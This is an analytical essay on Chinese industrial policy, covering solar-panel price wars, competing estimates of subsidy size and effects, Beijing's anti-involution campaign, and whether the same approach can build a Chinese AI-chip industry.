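Solar panels are made in four main stages. Factories purify silicon into polysilicon, melt it and slice it into thin wafers, turn the wafers into cells that generate electricity, and assemble the cells into panels, which the industry calls modules. Kroeber says that from about 2005 Chinese officials wanted firms at every stage.

City governments provided much of the early support for solar firms, giving them cheap land, tax breaks and cash from 2007. The firms exported most of what they made. Suntech grew this way in Wuxi, and LDK Solar in Xinyu. By 2011 Suntech was the world's largest panel maker. Then the euro-area debt crisis and cuts to European solar subsidies weakened demand abroad while new Chinese factories kept opening. Suntech defaulted on its debts in 2013, its main Chinese subsidiary went into bankruptcy, and LDK went into liquidation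 the next year. Another Chinese company, Shunfeng, bought Suntech's Wuxi business and kept making panels there.

The industry as a whole kept growing, helped by national subsidies for installing panels in China. By 2019 Chinese firms made 63 per cent of the world's panels and filed 89 per cent of its solar patents. Between 2004 and 2019 the world price of panels fell by 91 per cent, while installed capacity rose 173-fold, or about 7.4 doublings. That gives a learning rate of roughly 28 per cent, meaning that the price fell by that much with each doubling of capacity. The learning rate for costs may be lower, because part of the fall in price came from makers' shrinking profits.

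A second and much larger boom followed China's pledge in 2020 to reach carbon neutrality by 2060. Local governments again offered land, tax breaks and finance. In 2024 the world's factories could make more than twice as many panels as people installed, according to CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*. Panel prices halved in 2023 and fell by another 25 per cent in 2024.

Record demand did not solve the manufacturers' problems. *Snapshot 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA-PVPS), estimates that China installed about 415 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2025, around 60 per cent of the world's total. In the first nine months of 2026, new installations in China fell 54 per cent from a year earlier, to 110.8 gigawatts by the official count.

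The Chinese journalist Wei (2026), in *Funds Bet on the Bottom of the Solar Cycle*, reported that 19 of 22 listed companies in the main solar supply chain lost money in those nine months, and that the 22 together lost ¥31.4 billion. Longi, one of the largest, has now made a loss for 12 quarters in a row, and its liabilities have risen from 57 to 67 per cent of its assets. Most of the large firms lost less in the third quarter than in the second. But by Wei's figures the industry held 587,000 tonnes of polysilicon at the end of October, more than six months' supply, although the plants were already running far below capacity.

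None of this has weakened China's dominance of the industry. The country has about 85 per cent of the world's manufacturing capacity across the solar supply chain and 95 per cent for wafers, according to International Energy Agency figures in pv magazine's *China's clean tech manufacturing dominance a supply chain risk* (2026).

### Why a price war can lower costs for good

Firms have gone on selling at a loss for three years because a factory costs money whether it runs or not. Suppose a panel maker spends ¥0.60 a watt on silicon, glass, power and wages, and needs another ¥0.10 a watt to pay off the factory. If the price falls to ¥0.65, the company loses ¥0.05 on every watt it sells, but if it closes, it still owes the ¥0.10. So it keeps running, as do all its competitors, and the price can fall to ¥0.60, the cash cost of making one more watt. The industry is roughly at that point now. Yicai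 Global's *Chinese PV Firms Show Signs of Improvement* (2026) reports that the wafer maker TCL Zhonghuan said in its latest results that prices were moving narrowly around cash costs.

At that point a company can survive only by spending less per watt than its rivals. It cuts thinner wafers, uses less silver in each cell or buys machines that make more efficient cells. If it gets its spending down to ¥0.50 per watt, it makes money at a price of ¥0.65 while the others don't. But its rivals hire its engineers and buy the same machines, so the advantage soon disappears and the price falls again. Each firm has a good reason to invest, but their combined investment destroys their profits.

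Bankruptcy lowers costs as well. If a factory that cost ¥1 billion fails and a competitor buys it for ¥300 million, the new owner needs only ¥0.03 a watt to pay for it, compared with ¥0.10 for the old owner. The shareholders, banks and city governments that financed the factory bear the loss. Rivaton says that the engineers and managers of failed firms quickly find work at new ones and take their knowledge with them.

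Only some of the fall in price is permanent. Manufacturers will still know how to cut thinner wafers, but the part of the discount that comes at shareholders' expense will disappear when enough of them give up. Long price wars can also slow the learning. Wang and Kroeber, who admire the system, point out that companies with tiny profits can't spend as much on research, and that subsidies keep weak firms in business and prices low for everyone.

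So far the price war seems to favour better technology. According to *A Look Through the Solar Industry's Third-Quarter Reports* (Yin, 2026), Aiko, which makes panels with all their electrical contacts on the back, was the only one of eight leading manufacturers to report a profit in the third quarter of 2026. Its panels sell abroad for 10 to 50 per cent more than the standard type. But the profit was only ¥45 million, and Wei notes that Aiko would have made a loss without one-off items.

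### Whether subsidies created the rivalry

One objection is that local subsidies paid for this competition by drawing firms in and keeping weak ones open. Kroeber would not disagree, since he describes the state as a fund that backs many competing companies. If so, it makes little sense to treat competition and subsidies as rival explanations for the lead.

In 2024 the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, blamed subsidies for China's overcapacity. Yao Yang (2024) agreed that China had overcapacity but disputed the cause. According to Project Syndicate's *Can China Get Out of Its Rut?*, he thinks Chinese households save so much and buy so little that factories compete for too few customers. Sorensen, in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, agrees that customers are missing but blames government policies that favour industry at households' expense. Household consumption is 40 per cent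 of GDP in China and 58 per cent in Thailand, a slightly poorer country. Huang Yiping, Yao's dean at Peking University, takes a view closer to Yellen's. In an interview summarised in The East is Read's *Huang Yiping*, he blames local governments' investment binges.

High saving can explain why China as a whole makes more than it buys, but not why the surplus is so large in solar panels and cars. Local governments are the better explanation for that, because they chose to support those industries.

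Banares-Sanchez and colleagues tested the effect of that support on solar firms. They read every solar regulation in a legal database and found that 43 of China's 358 cities had subsidised solar by 2020. They compared each of these cities with others that had been on a similar path before the subsidies but never introduced any. Subsidies raised a city's solar patents by 64 per cent on average, and its output, exports and number of solar firms also rose. The effects lasted for years. The researchers found no effect from policies that offered encouragement but no money.

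Growth in one city might have come at another's expense, so the researchers also built a model of the whole country, in which firms could take business from firms in other cities but also learn from them. In the model, local subsidies explain 40 to 50 per cent of the growth in innovation and revenue and of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, before counting any gain for the climate.

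These estimates may understate the effect of subsidies, because a database of regulations would miss private deals between a mayor and a company, and some cities counted as giving nothing may have helped their firms too. The data also end in 2020, so the $1.65 figure excludes the losses since 2023. Still, this is better evidence than either side usually offers, and it fully supports neither. Subsidies had large effects, but mostly through learning, and in a later summary Banares-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) report that what subsidised firms learned also spread to firms in other cities. The same money would probably achieve much less in an industry with few rivals and few experienced suppliers.

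Defenders of the know-how view also point to timing. Guo (2026), in *Subsidies do not explain China's competitiveness*, notes that subsidies to listed firms in China's new industries fell substantially relative to the firms' size between 2023 and 2025, just as those industries made their strongest gains. But if the benefits of a subsidy last for years, as they did in solar, money that cities spent a decade earlier may explain much of the gains of 2025.

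The solar result may not carry over to every industry. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues think it was probably possible partly because solar was a young industry in which firms still had a lot to learn. They contrast it with shipbuilding, an older industry where firms have less left to learn from experience.

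## How much of the lead subsidies explain, and what they cost

Chinese firms won a large share of the world market in both solar panels and ships with government help, but the help seems to have been much more worthwhile in solar. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur found in *China's Industrial Policy* that support for shipbuilding greatly raised investment and market share but left the industry fragmented and many yards idle. In their view, subsidies for production and investment made some sense for a government that wanted market share, but subsidies that drew new yards into the industry wasted money.

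Several recent studies use data on hundreds or thousands of firms to estimate how much subsidies matter for manufacturing as a whole, which two industries alone can't show. Their estimates of the size of the support differ, and their findings on what it achieves differ even more.

### How large the support is

The highest of the usual estimates comes from *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to value the cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land given to favoured industries. The total is about 4 per cent of GDP a year, and was 4.4 per cent in 2023.

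To get a national figure, the IMF economists assumed that unlisted firms receive support at the same rate as listed ones. DiPippo and colleagues doubt this. Listed firms had about 25 per cent of manufacturing revenue in 2023, but a study of 2007–2013 found that they received 30 to 50 per cent of subsidies to all industrial firms. If listed firms get, say, 40 per cent of the subsidies and make 25 per cent of the sales, then unlisted firms get only half as much per yuan of sales, and the IMF figure is too high. But the figure also leaves out purchasing preferences, import barriers and local-content rules, which nobody knows how to price.

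The lower estimate, from a CSIS study that counted more conservatively, put China's spending at 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2019. Even that is far above the study's figures for China's main competitors, which were 0.67 per cent for South Korea, 0.50 for Japan and 0.39 for the United States.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a database of the grants, tax concessions and below-market loans that 525 of the world's largest industrial companies, in 15 sectors, received from 2005 to 2024. OECD (2026) reported that Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support as firms in OECD countries, depending on the region. According to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, support in 2024 averaged 3.1 per cent of sales for large Chinese firms, 1.2 per cent in North America and 0.5 per cent in Europe.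 Chinese chipmakers received the most, over 8 per cent of sales. The exception was solar, where panel makers in OECD countries received more support than Chinese ones in 2023 and 2024.

Cheap credit makes up 1.7 points of the Chinese 3.1 per cent, and this is the part that Chinese economists dispute. The OECD estimates the interest a firm would have paid without government help and counts the difference as a subsidy. For China, it starts from the loan prime rate, a reference rate that banks use in pricing loans, and adds a margin for risk. Zhu and Guo (2026), of the Chinese think tank CF40, reply in *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China's Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* that banks priced 48.8 per cent of loans below the loan prime rate in March 2026, so it is closer to an average than to the best rate a good customer can get.

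In *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, Yuankun Li (2026) tested how much the choice of benchmark interest rate matters by applying a simplified version of the OECD's method to 147 large Chinese listed firms. Starting from the loan prime rate made the estimated credit subsidy 5.65 times as large as starting from the rate at which Chinese banks lend to one another, the kind of rate the OECD has used for other countries. It was almost 17 times as large as an estimate based on government bond yields. Li, who works at a state research academy, does not claim that the OECD's full estimate would shrink by as much.

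This objection is serious, but it doesn't explain away the whole gap. Grants and tax breaks alone came to 1.4 per cent of Chinese firms' sales in 2024, more than North American or European firms got from all three kinds of support together. A rate that half of all borrowers get may still be subsidised. Rhodium Group's *Far From Normal* argues that below-market borrowing is so common in China largely because the state owns so much of the banking system. The OECD's data also leave out cheap land and cheap equity, which would raise the Chinese figure.

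### How much market share the support bought

The OECD's most quoted finding is that subsidies explain about 22 per cent of the market-share gains of firms that grew, but almost 60 per cent of the gains of Chinese firms. The statistics behind it are in *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (OECD, 2025), which covers 482 firms from 2005 to 2022. The paper takes each firm's subsidies as a share of its revenue, subtracts the average for its competitors, and finds that firms with more support than their rivals gained market share in the same year. An extra percentage point of subsidy brought a gain of 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points of the world market, depending on the method. For comparison, the median firm's share moves by only 0.123 points a year.

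The OECD arrived at "60 per cent" by multiplying this effect by the subsidies that firms received and comparing the result with their actual gains in market share. Suppose a firm gets two points more subsidy than its rivals, and each point adds 0.1 points of market share a year. The predicted gain is 0.2 points a year. If the firm actually gained 0.4 points, subsidies explain half of it.

The two headline percentages are not directly comparable. OECD researchers calculated the 22 per cent for firms in any country whose market share rose, but the Chinese figure for all firms headquartered in China, apparently including those that lost market share. Including those losses would reduce the total gain to be explained and so raise the percentage attributed to subsidies. The researchers also found no evidence that a given subsidy helps a Chinese firm more than a foreign one; Chinese firms gained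 more from subsidies because they received more.

Market share here includes sales in a firm's home market as well as abroad. The Bank of Finland's summary presents the finding as one about exports, but Chinese firms made their gains mainly in China in most sectors. Exceptions include solar panels, ships and semiconductors. The OECD researchers acknowledge that barriers to foreign firms may have contributed to these gains. When they tested grants, tax breaks and cheap loans separately, most of the estimated effects on market share were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

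China's commerce ministry rejected the result, saying it attributed the gains "solely" to subsidies and ignored scale, efficiency and technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China rejects OECD report*. That is unfair, since the OECD attributes about 60 per cent of the gains to subsidies and leaves the rest to other causes. There is good evidence that subsidies raise market share, but the 60 per cent estimate is rough and depends on a disputed interest rate.

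### Why cause is hard to establish

The effects of subsidies are hard to measure because governments do not hand them out at random. Beijing often backs industries that are already rising, and cities tend to back firms that are already doing well. If a city gives a grant to a battery maker because its orders doubled last year, and they double again this year, the grant will look effective even if it did nothing. When a government instead pays to keep failing firms open, subsidies will look harmful because the firms that get them do badly.

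The OECD researchers used two methods to deal with this. The first predicts each firm's subsidy from something other than the firm's performance, and uses only that predicted part to estimate the effect. The second gives more weight to firms whose subsidies are unusual for firms of their kind, which makes the heavily and lightly subsidised groups more alike. Both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully check. The first fails, for example, if whatever predicts the subsidy also affects sales in some other way.

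The data make the effect of subsidies even harder to measure. Unlisted companies, the vast majority of Chinese firms, don't have to disclose their subsidies. One estimate put all direct subsidies to companies in 2017 at $61 billion, 3.6 times what listed firms reported. More than 98 per cent of listed firms received subsidies in 2020, according to research that Rhodium Group cites, so studies have hardly any unsubsidised firms to use as a comparison group and mostly compare firms that got a lot with firms that got a little.

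### Winning sales while losing productivity

Total factor productivity is how much output a firm or country gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Branstetter, Li and Ren (2022), in *Picking Winners?*, estimated it for China's listed companies from 2007 to 2018, when their disclosed subsidies rose from $4 billion to $29 billion a year. They found that less productive firms tended to get more money and that their productivity slipped further afterwards. They also used a language model to sort the subsidies into seven types by stated purpose, and found that grants for research or new equipment did no better than the rest.

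Employment rose in the year a firm received subsidies. Stanford SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary of the published version, adds that employment later fell, possibly because firms had inflated their workforces to qualify. Much of the money seems to have served social and political goals, which may explain why it did so little for productivity.

Branstetter and his co-authors call their analysis largely descriptive, so it doesn't prove that the grants caused the damage. The analysis covers only cash grants to large, mature companies, and some earlier research found that subsidies work better for small and young firms.

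The OECD researchers also found that subsidies had no effect, or a negative one, on the productivity of the firms whose market share they raised. In the OECD's *Subsidies and market share in the global steel industry*, firms with larger grants and cheaper loans tended to gain share even when they were less productive than their rivals.

A subsidy can raise a country's market share while making the country poorer. Suppose a Chinese factory uses ¥90 of labour, materials and capital to make a part that a Korean factory can make for ¥85. With a subsidy of ¥15, the Chinese factory can sell the part for ¥80, win the customer and still make ¥5. Taxpayers lose ¥15 and the firm gains ¥5, so China loses ¥10 on each part, which is the difference between the ¥90 of resources it used and the ¥80 it earned.

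Subsidies can also hurt firms that don't receive them. Görg, of the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, and his co-authors found that unsubsidised Chinese firms generally had slower productivity growth if they operated in a cluster where others got subsidies. This tended to outweigh the direct effect on subsidised firms. Local governments add to the waste by copying each other's policies. Firms in cities that did so ended up with lower revenue, profits and productivity, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*.

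The IMF economists modelled how industrial policies change the distribution of labour and capital among firms. They found that subsidies led to too much production in favoured industries, while trade and regulatory barriers held production down. Overall, they estimated that the policies lowered the level of China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 per cent. This means China produces roughly 1.2 per cent less each year than the same workers and machines could produce if they were better distributed, not that its annual growth rate is 1.2 percentage points lower.

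The 1.2 per cent is lost output, which is different from the 4 per cent of GDP that the support costs. Most of the 4 per cent is money transferred from one group of Chinese people to another. A government that wants to depend less on foreign suppliers might accept a 1.2 per cent loss.

The estimate covers only misallocation, so it leaves out the gains from learning that economists found in batteries and solar panels. If the Chinese factory in the example cuts its cost from ¥90 to ¥75 with practice, it can sell at ¥80 without a subsidy and the country earns money on every part. Whether industrial policy raises or lowers productivity in the long run therefore depends heavily on how much an industry still has to learn.

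### When cheap credit corrects a distortion

The IMF result also depends on what the economy would look like without the policies. *Do Industrial Policies Improve Efficiency?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that capital in China was already badly distributed, so a policy that moves it might improve the distribution.

If an extra ¥100 earns ¥20 a year in one industry and only ¥5 in another, moving it from the second to the first gains the country ¥15 a year. In a well-functioning capital market, investors would keep moving money until the returns were equal, but in China they don't move enough of it. The government can help by offering cheaper loans to the high-return industry. But cheap loans also keep open companies that would have closed if they had to pay normal interest, which economists call "zombies".

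Chen and colleagues found both effects in tax-survey data on firms from 2009 to 2020. Industries with higher profit margins paid less for credit, and industries with more subsidised credit had more zombie firms. They then used a model to weigh the two effects, and estimated that manufacturing lost about 2.9 per cent of its potential productivity to misallocation with preferential credit and would have lost 5.5 per cent without it.

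This contradicts the IMF paper less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues study one instrument, while the IMF economists combine several, and cheap credit could do some good within a package that does harm overall. The OECD's results partly support this, since cheap loans did less damage to productivity and profits in China than elsewhere.

However, the finding holds only if credit goes where returns are high. The data end in 2020, before the second solar boom and the worst of the price wars. The 16 listed solar firms in Zhu and Guo's sample lost ¥28.7 billion in 2024 and ¥35.5 billion in 2025. By Chen and colleagues' logic, cheap loans to build more solar factories would now worsen the misallocation.

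### Less cash, more mandates

Cash subsidies to listed firms have fallen by about a quarter since 2022, and tax breaks by about a sixth. As a share of those firms' revenue, cash subsidies fell from 0.46 per cent in 2020 to 0.29 per cent in 2025. DiPippo and colleagues think strained budgets are a significant reason. Government revenue has not grown since 2020, even before adjusting for inflation, and the combined budget deficit reached 9 per cent of GDP in 2025.

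Other sources of money are also under pressure. The number of new guidance funds fell by 32 per cent in 2024, and the capital pledged to them fell by 37 per cent, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Banks have little room to make up the difference, because years of cheap lending to local governments and weak state companies have squeezed the margin between what they earn on loans and what they pay depositors.

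Beijing is using mandates more, partly to get around this shortage of money. State-owned companies bought about ¥38 trillion of goods and services in 2022, more than ten times what the government bought under its procurement law. A requirement that they favor Chinese machinery can therefore create a lot of demand without appearing in the budget. DiPippo and colleagues leave open whether this is more efficient than paying subsidies or just builds up unfunded obligations.

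The fall in cash subsidies also partly reflects a change in who receives the money. The central government provided ¥150 billion in 2024 and ¥300 billion in 2025 for households that traded in old cars, appliances and other goods for new ones. Manufacturers benefit, but company accounts probably don't show this benefit as a subsidy. Some cities suspended payments in 2025 when the money ran out, and the 2026 budget is smaller, at ¥250 billion.

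Zhu and Guo go further and conclude from the decline that China's new industries no longer need subsidies. They studied more than 5,300 listed firms from 2018 to 2025. BYD's subsidies stayed at around ¥2–3 billion a year while its profits grew ninefold, so subsidies fell from 58 per cent of net profit to about 7 per cent. About two-thirds of all subsidies went to what they call the old economy, and listed firms in construction, utilities and transport took on just over half of the new debt. In the first half of 2026, exports of electric cars, lithium batteries and solar cells rose by 51.6 per cent from a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *Economist Challenges OECD View That Subsidies Fueled China's Emerging Industries* (2026).

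Zhu and Guo's comparison is weakened by how they sorted companies into the new and old economies. They did so partly by profitability, so the new economy would be expected to earn more and borrow less. Many traditional carmakers ended up in the old economy, together with their subsidies. Zhu and Guo's figures for 2018, when subsidies were worth more than half of BYD's profit, support the view that subsidies mattered most when the industry was young.

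Their evidence is more convincing about the present. BYD could probably manage without grants today, though that doesn't mean it could have in 2018. Chipmakers are in a different position. At SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, subsidies still came to 22 per cent of net profit and 2.3 per cent of revenue in 2025. If budgets stay tight, Beijing will have to choose which industries to keep subsidising, and the current five-year plan gives chips top priority.

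### The campaign against involution

Beijing has also turned against the price wars that its own policies encouraged. RAND's *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China* (2025) points out that Xi urged officials in September 2023 to build "new quality productive forces", meaning advanced industries, and within two years complained about copycat investment.

In early July 2025 the Central Financial and Economic Commission, a top Party body, called for regulation of disorderly low-price competition and the orderly closure of outdated factories (Shi, 2025, *What Does Anti-Involution Truly Mean?*). Seventeen carmakers had already promised in June to pay their suppliers within 60 days, and the largest solar glass makers planned to cut output by 30 per cent from July (Caixin Global, 2025, *Tackling Involution, Restoring the Role of Price Signals*). Late payment is in effect an interest-free loan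 from suppliers, which helps carmakers to afford price cuts.

Ten years earlier, the Chinese government dealt with a similar problem by setting quotas for capacity cuts and shutting old plants. This time most of the excess is in private firms, which officials can't close so easily. They have relied instead on laws against selling below cost, on discouraging buyers from always taking the lowest bid, and on mergers, according to Caixin Global's *China's New Cure for Price Wars* (2025). In January 2026 the finance ministry said it would cancel tax rebates on exports of solar products and batteries.

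The campaign became more specific on 6 August 2026, when eight polysilicon makers pledged not to sell any solar product below its full cost, as calculated under an industry accounting standard. Zhang (2026), in *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, reports that they hold more than 90 per cent of the country's effective capacity. They agreed to accept inspections, report one another for violations and retire plants that use too much energy. In many countries, competition authorities would regard a price floor agreed by firms with 90 per cent of an industry as a cartel. A week before the pledge, China's market regulator had met solar companies and urged them to comply with pricing rules.

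Chinese law already banned dumping below cost, but nobody had specified how to calculate that cost. On 10 September the planning commission and the market regulator issued a notice explaining how (Xinhua, *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products*, 2026). In principle, regulators should use the firm's own cost of making the product. If they can't calculate it, they should refer to the industry average and allow some margin below it.

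The choice between each firm's own cost and the industry average as the measure matters a lot. Suppose an efficient factory can make a panel for ¥0.60 a watt, including the cost of the plant, and an inefficient one for ¥0.70. If each has to cover its own cost, neither can sell at a loss, but the efficient factory can still charge ¥0.62 and take the other's customers. A floor near the industry average of ¥0.65 would keep the efficient factory from using much of its advantage, so the inefficient one would survive longer. Firms know their costs better than regulators do, and those with high costs have a strong incentive to make the calculation difficult.

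There are few signs that the pledges have ended the losses. The producer price index rose 0.4 per cent in August after falling 0.7 per cent in July, but the statistics bureau attributed the rise partly to demand from industrial upgrading. Nearly all the leading solar firms still lost money in the third quarter. The consultancy Oxford Economics had expected the losses to continue, and doubted that China had the will to cut capacity or stimulate consumption, according to Jennings in *Why China's anti-involution fight could be less punchy than 2015's supply-side reform*.

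If the campaign against price wars succeeds, it could also do harm. DiPippo and colleagues worry that centralisation may suppress the experimentation behind China's earlier gains. A similar concern applies to ending price wars, because the pressure that drives firms into losses also made the survivors improve. But price wars also reduce research budgets, and a rule based on each firm's own costs would still reward the lowest-cost producer. So the risk is greatest if officials use the campaign to protect existing firms, whether through price floors based on averages or by blocking new entrants.

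### Too much supply or too little demand

Some economists dispute that China has an overcapacity problem. In slides titled *Overcapacity*, Guo argues that high investment does not mean capacity is growing quickly. Chinese manufacturers invested about ¥17 trillion in fixed assets in 2023, but their long-term assets grew by only about ¥3.6 trillion because much of the spending replaced old equipment. Guo is right that investment is not all expansion, but a new machine often makes more than the one it replaces. A national total also can't rule out overcapacity in individual industries such as solar, where few would deny it.

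A stronger objection is that the campaign treats a symptom. In *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem*, an essay for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, Li Wei argues, much as Yao Yang does, that weak domestic demand is a deeper problem than excess production. His *The Chinese Economy Needs to Break Out of the Overcapacity Trap*, written in 2015 during an earlier slump in factory prices, instead blamed China's growth model for creating the excess. The two positions are closer than they sound, since overcapacity is the gap between what factories can make and what people will buy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes involution as a concentrated version of this old imbalance, in which output keeps growing faster than domestic demand.

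The emphasis affects what the government should do. Price rules don't create demand. If every solar firm charged its full cost and nobody bought more panels, the factories would still run at half capacity. The price floor might even rise, because a half-idle plant would spread its fixed costs over fewer panels. A plant that needs ¥0.10 a watt to cover its fixed costs at full capacity needs ¥0.20 at half capacity. Closing factories would solve that problem, but the workers and local governments that depend on them would have less to spend, which would weaken demand further.

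So far, customers abroad have bought much of the surplus. China's trade surplus in manufactured goods is roughly 10 per cent of its GDP. Germany, Japan and South Korea have similar surpluses relative to GDP, but China's economy is so much larger that the rest of the world has never had to absorb this much from one country. Caixin Global judged in December 2025 that the campaign's success would depend more on a revival of demand abroad than on demand at home. Foreign governments are responding to the surplus with tariffs and subsidies of their own.

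## The view that the same method will work for AI hardware

Beijing now tries to restrain investment in solar panels, but it supports AI chips in much the way it once supported panels and electric cars. Some observers expect the same result. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, made this case when he interviewed Arthur Kroeber. He expects SMIC to make chips as good as the H100 within five to ten years. After that, he thinks, the contest will depend on who can add chips, power and data centres fastest, which is what China does best. He asked Kroeber how China could fail to dominate AI by 2035.

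*High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that China had a path to overtake the United States, partly because of its push into chip design and manufacturing. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a summer 2026 essay in American Affairs, argues that China became a rival to the United States by selling good-enough products at very low prices, and that Americans who dismiss Chinese AI as second-rate are about to be surprised again.

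None of them lays the transfer argument out step by step. It seems to need five premises:

1. AI hardware is a manufactured good, so it gets cheaper and better as factories make more of it.
2. China catches up where the state can guarantee buyers and bear losses for years.
3. The engineers, suppliers and building speed behind cars and batteries will also serve AI hardware.
4. A good-enough product that is cheap and plentiful beats a better one that is scarce.
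5. There is time for all this to happen.

### Is AI hardware like other manufactured goods?

Chinese factories already make, in large volumes, much of what goes into a data centre, including servers, transformers, cooling equipment and batteries. China's electronics manufacturers took in ¥9.41 trillion in the first half of 2026, 18.5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Chip sales grew by 20.2 per cent in 2025, and chip exports passed $200 billion for the first time. These totals cover all chips, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines, so they are weak evidence about AI accelerators.

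AI accelerators are also manufactured goods, and they get cheaper as factories gain experience and raise their yields. This premise would fail if cost and quality depended mainly on things a factory can't gain by producing more, such as machines that nobody will sell it.

Software makes AI chips harder to replace than solar panels. A buyer can switch to a cheaper solar panel and change almost nothing else, but AI developers have built their models and tools around CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), a summary of South China Morning Post reporting, includes one researcher's estimate that moving an established project to Huawei's Ascend chips adds at least 50 per cent to its time and cost. This extra time and cost should shrink as more programmers use Ascend and improve its tools, but they first need a reason to use it.

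### Guaranteeing buyers

Since January 2026, government tenders have applied the 20 per cent price preference for Chinese-made products. This helps Chinese AI chips only modestly, because the largest buyers are private internet companies. Officials have pressed those companies in other ways. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told firms including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

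Chipmakers face a similar rule for their machinery. Reuters reported in December 2025 that companies seeking approval for new production lines had to show that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese. Officials relax the rule for the most advanced lines because Chinese machines aren't yet good enough. The quota therefore gives Chinese toolmakers customers and practice, but mostly with less advanced chips.

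The United States has unintentionally helped Chinese chipmakers by restricting sales of the best accelerators to China since 2022. In 2016, by contrast, China's industry ministry had to keep Korean batteries out of the home market itself. In May 2026 Washington extended its licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere, and in November it tightened the rules on renting Nvidia computing in overseas data centres, most of it in South-East Asia. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance responded by moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that Tencent may move as much as half. Huawei and other local firms had already overtaken Nvidia in China by June, according to ABC News'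 *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

The evidence for guaranteed demand is good, and better than it was for batteries at the same stage. But when the ministry protected battery makers, Chinese drivers only had to pay somewhat more for their cars. Chinese and US policies together protect Huawei, and the burden falls on the Chinese AI developers who are supposed to use its chips to win the AI race. Z.ai, one of the leading start-ups, has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model since the November rules.

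The premise would look much weaker if Chinese firms went back to Nvidia whenever they could. In August 2026 many were still training their most advanced models on its chips. Washington could also reopen the market, as it has partly done before, and Beijing would then have to stop Chinese companies from buying a better product.

### Paying for years of losses

The national chip fund has raised nearly ¥690 billion in three rounds. Wang and Kroeber estimate direct state support for semiconductors at over $100 billion since 2014. In June 2026 the fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC (Cao 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

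Smaller funds have followed, promising "patient capital" that will stay invested longer than the usual six or seven years. A group of chip companies launched one of ¥3.91 billion in June (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). A month later, Feng (2026) reported in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* that the state insurer China Life was forming another, worth $737 million. A national fund for AI firms has ¥60 billion of central money, and provinces that want a share usually have to add their own. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced ¥1 trillion of financing for the whole industry, from chips to applications.

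Much of the chip money has been misspent. Wang and Kroeber write that some of the projects were frauds and that more than a dozen senior figures in the industry have gone to jail since 2022, including the head of the national fund. They still think the support worked. SMIC has doubled its revenue since the United States sanctioned it in 2020, and it has learned to make seven-nanometre chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, reached that generation in 2018.

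It is less clear that losses will help the chip industry the way they helped the car industry. Officials had more than 400 carmakers to choose from. China has had many AI companies too, and about 80,000 of them have dissolved or deregistered in two years. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* treats these closures as a sign that industrial policy is working, not that the market is about to crash. But most of those firms presumably wrote software. A plant for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and very few Chinese companies can run one, so the state has few alternatives if SMIC falls short.

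Foreign rivals are also richer this time. Western panel makers gave up partly because Chinese firms could lose money for longer. Nvidia is very profitable, and so are its biggest customers. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that companies such as Google and Microsoft are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and that China has no equivalent.

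### Cheap computing, city by city

*Full Stack*, a June 2025 RAND study by Chan, Smith and colleagues, describes Chinese policy as covering every layer of AI, from chips to applications. Much of this policy subsidises the use of chips rather than their manufacture, as rebates once subsidised the purchase of electric cars. Local governments issue computing vouchers, which cover part of a start-up's cost of renting time in a data centre. National planners began to encourage the vouchers after a meeting in December 2023, and a typical one is worth $140,000 to $200,000, according to FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025).

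Cities try to outbid one another, as they did for car plants. Hangzhou, where the AI company DeepSeek is based, has promised ¥10 billion in vouchers over four years and pays up to 60 per cent of a firm's computing costs. Shanghai pays up to 80 per cent of the cost of training a model. Beijing's city government refunds 40 per cent of the bill for Chinese-made computing and 30 per cent for foreign. After the refunds, a start-up there would pay the same for both if the Chinese computing were priced about 17 per cent higher. The difference in refunds favours Chinese computing, but by much less than the 50 per cent penalty for moving a project off Nvidia.

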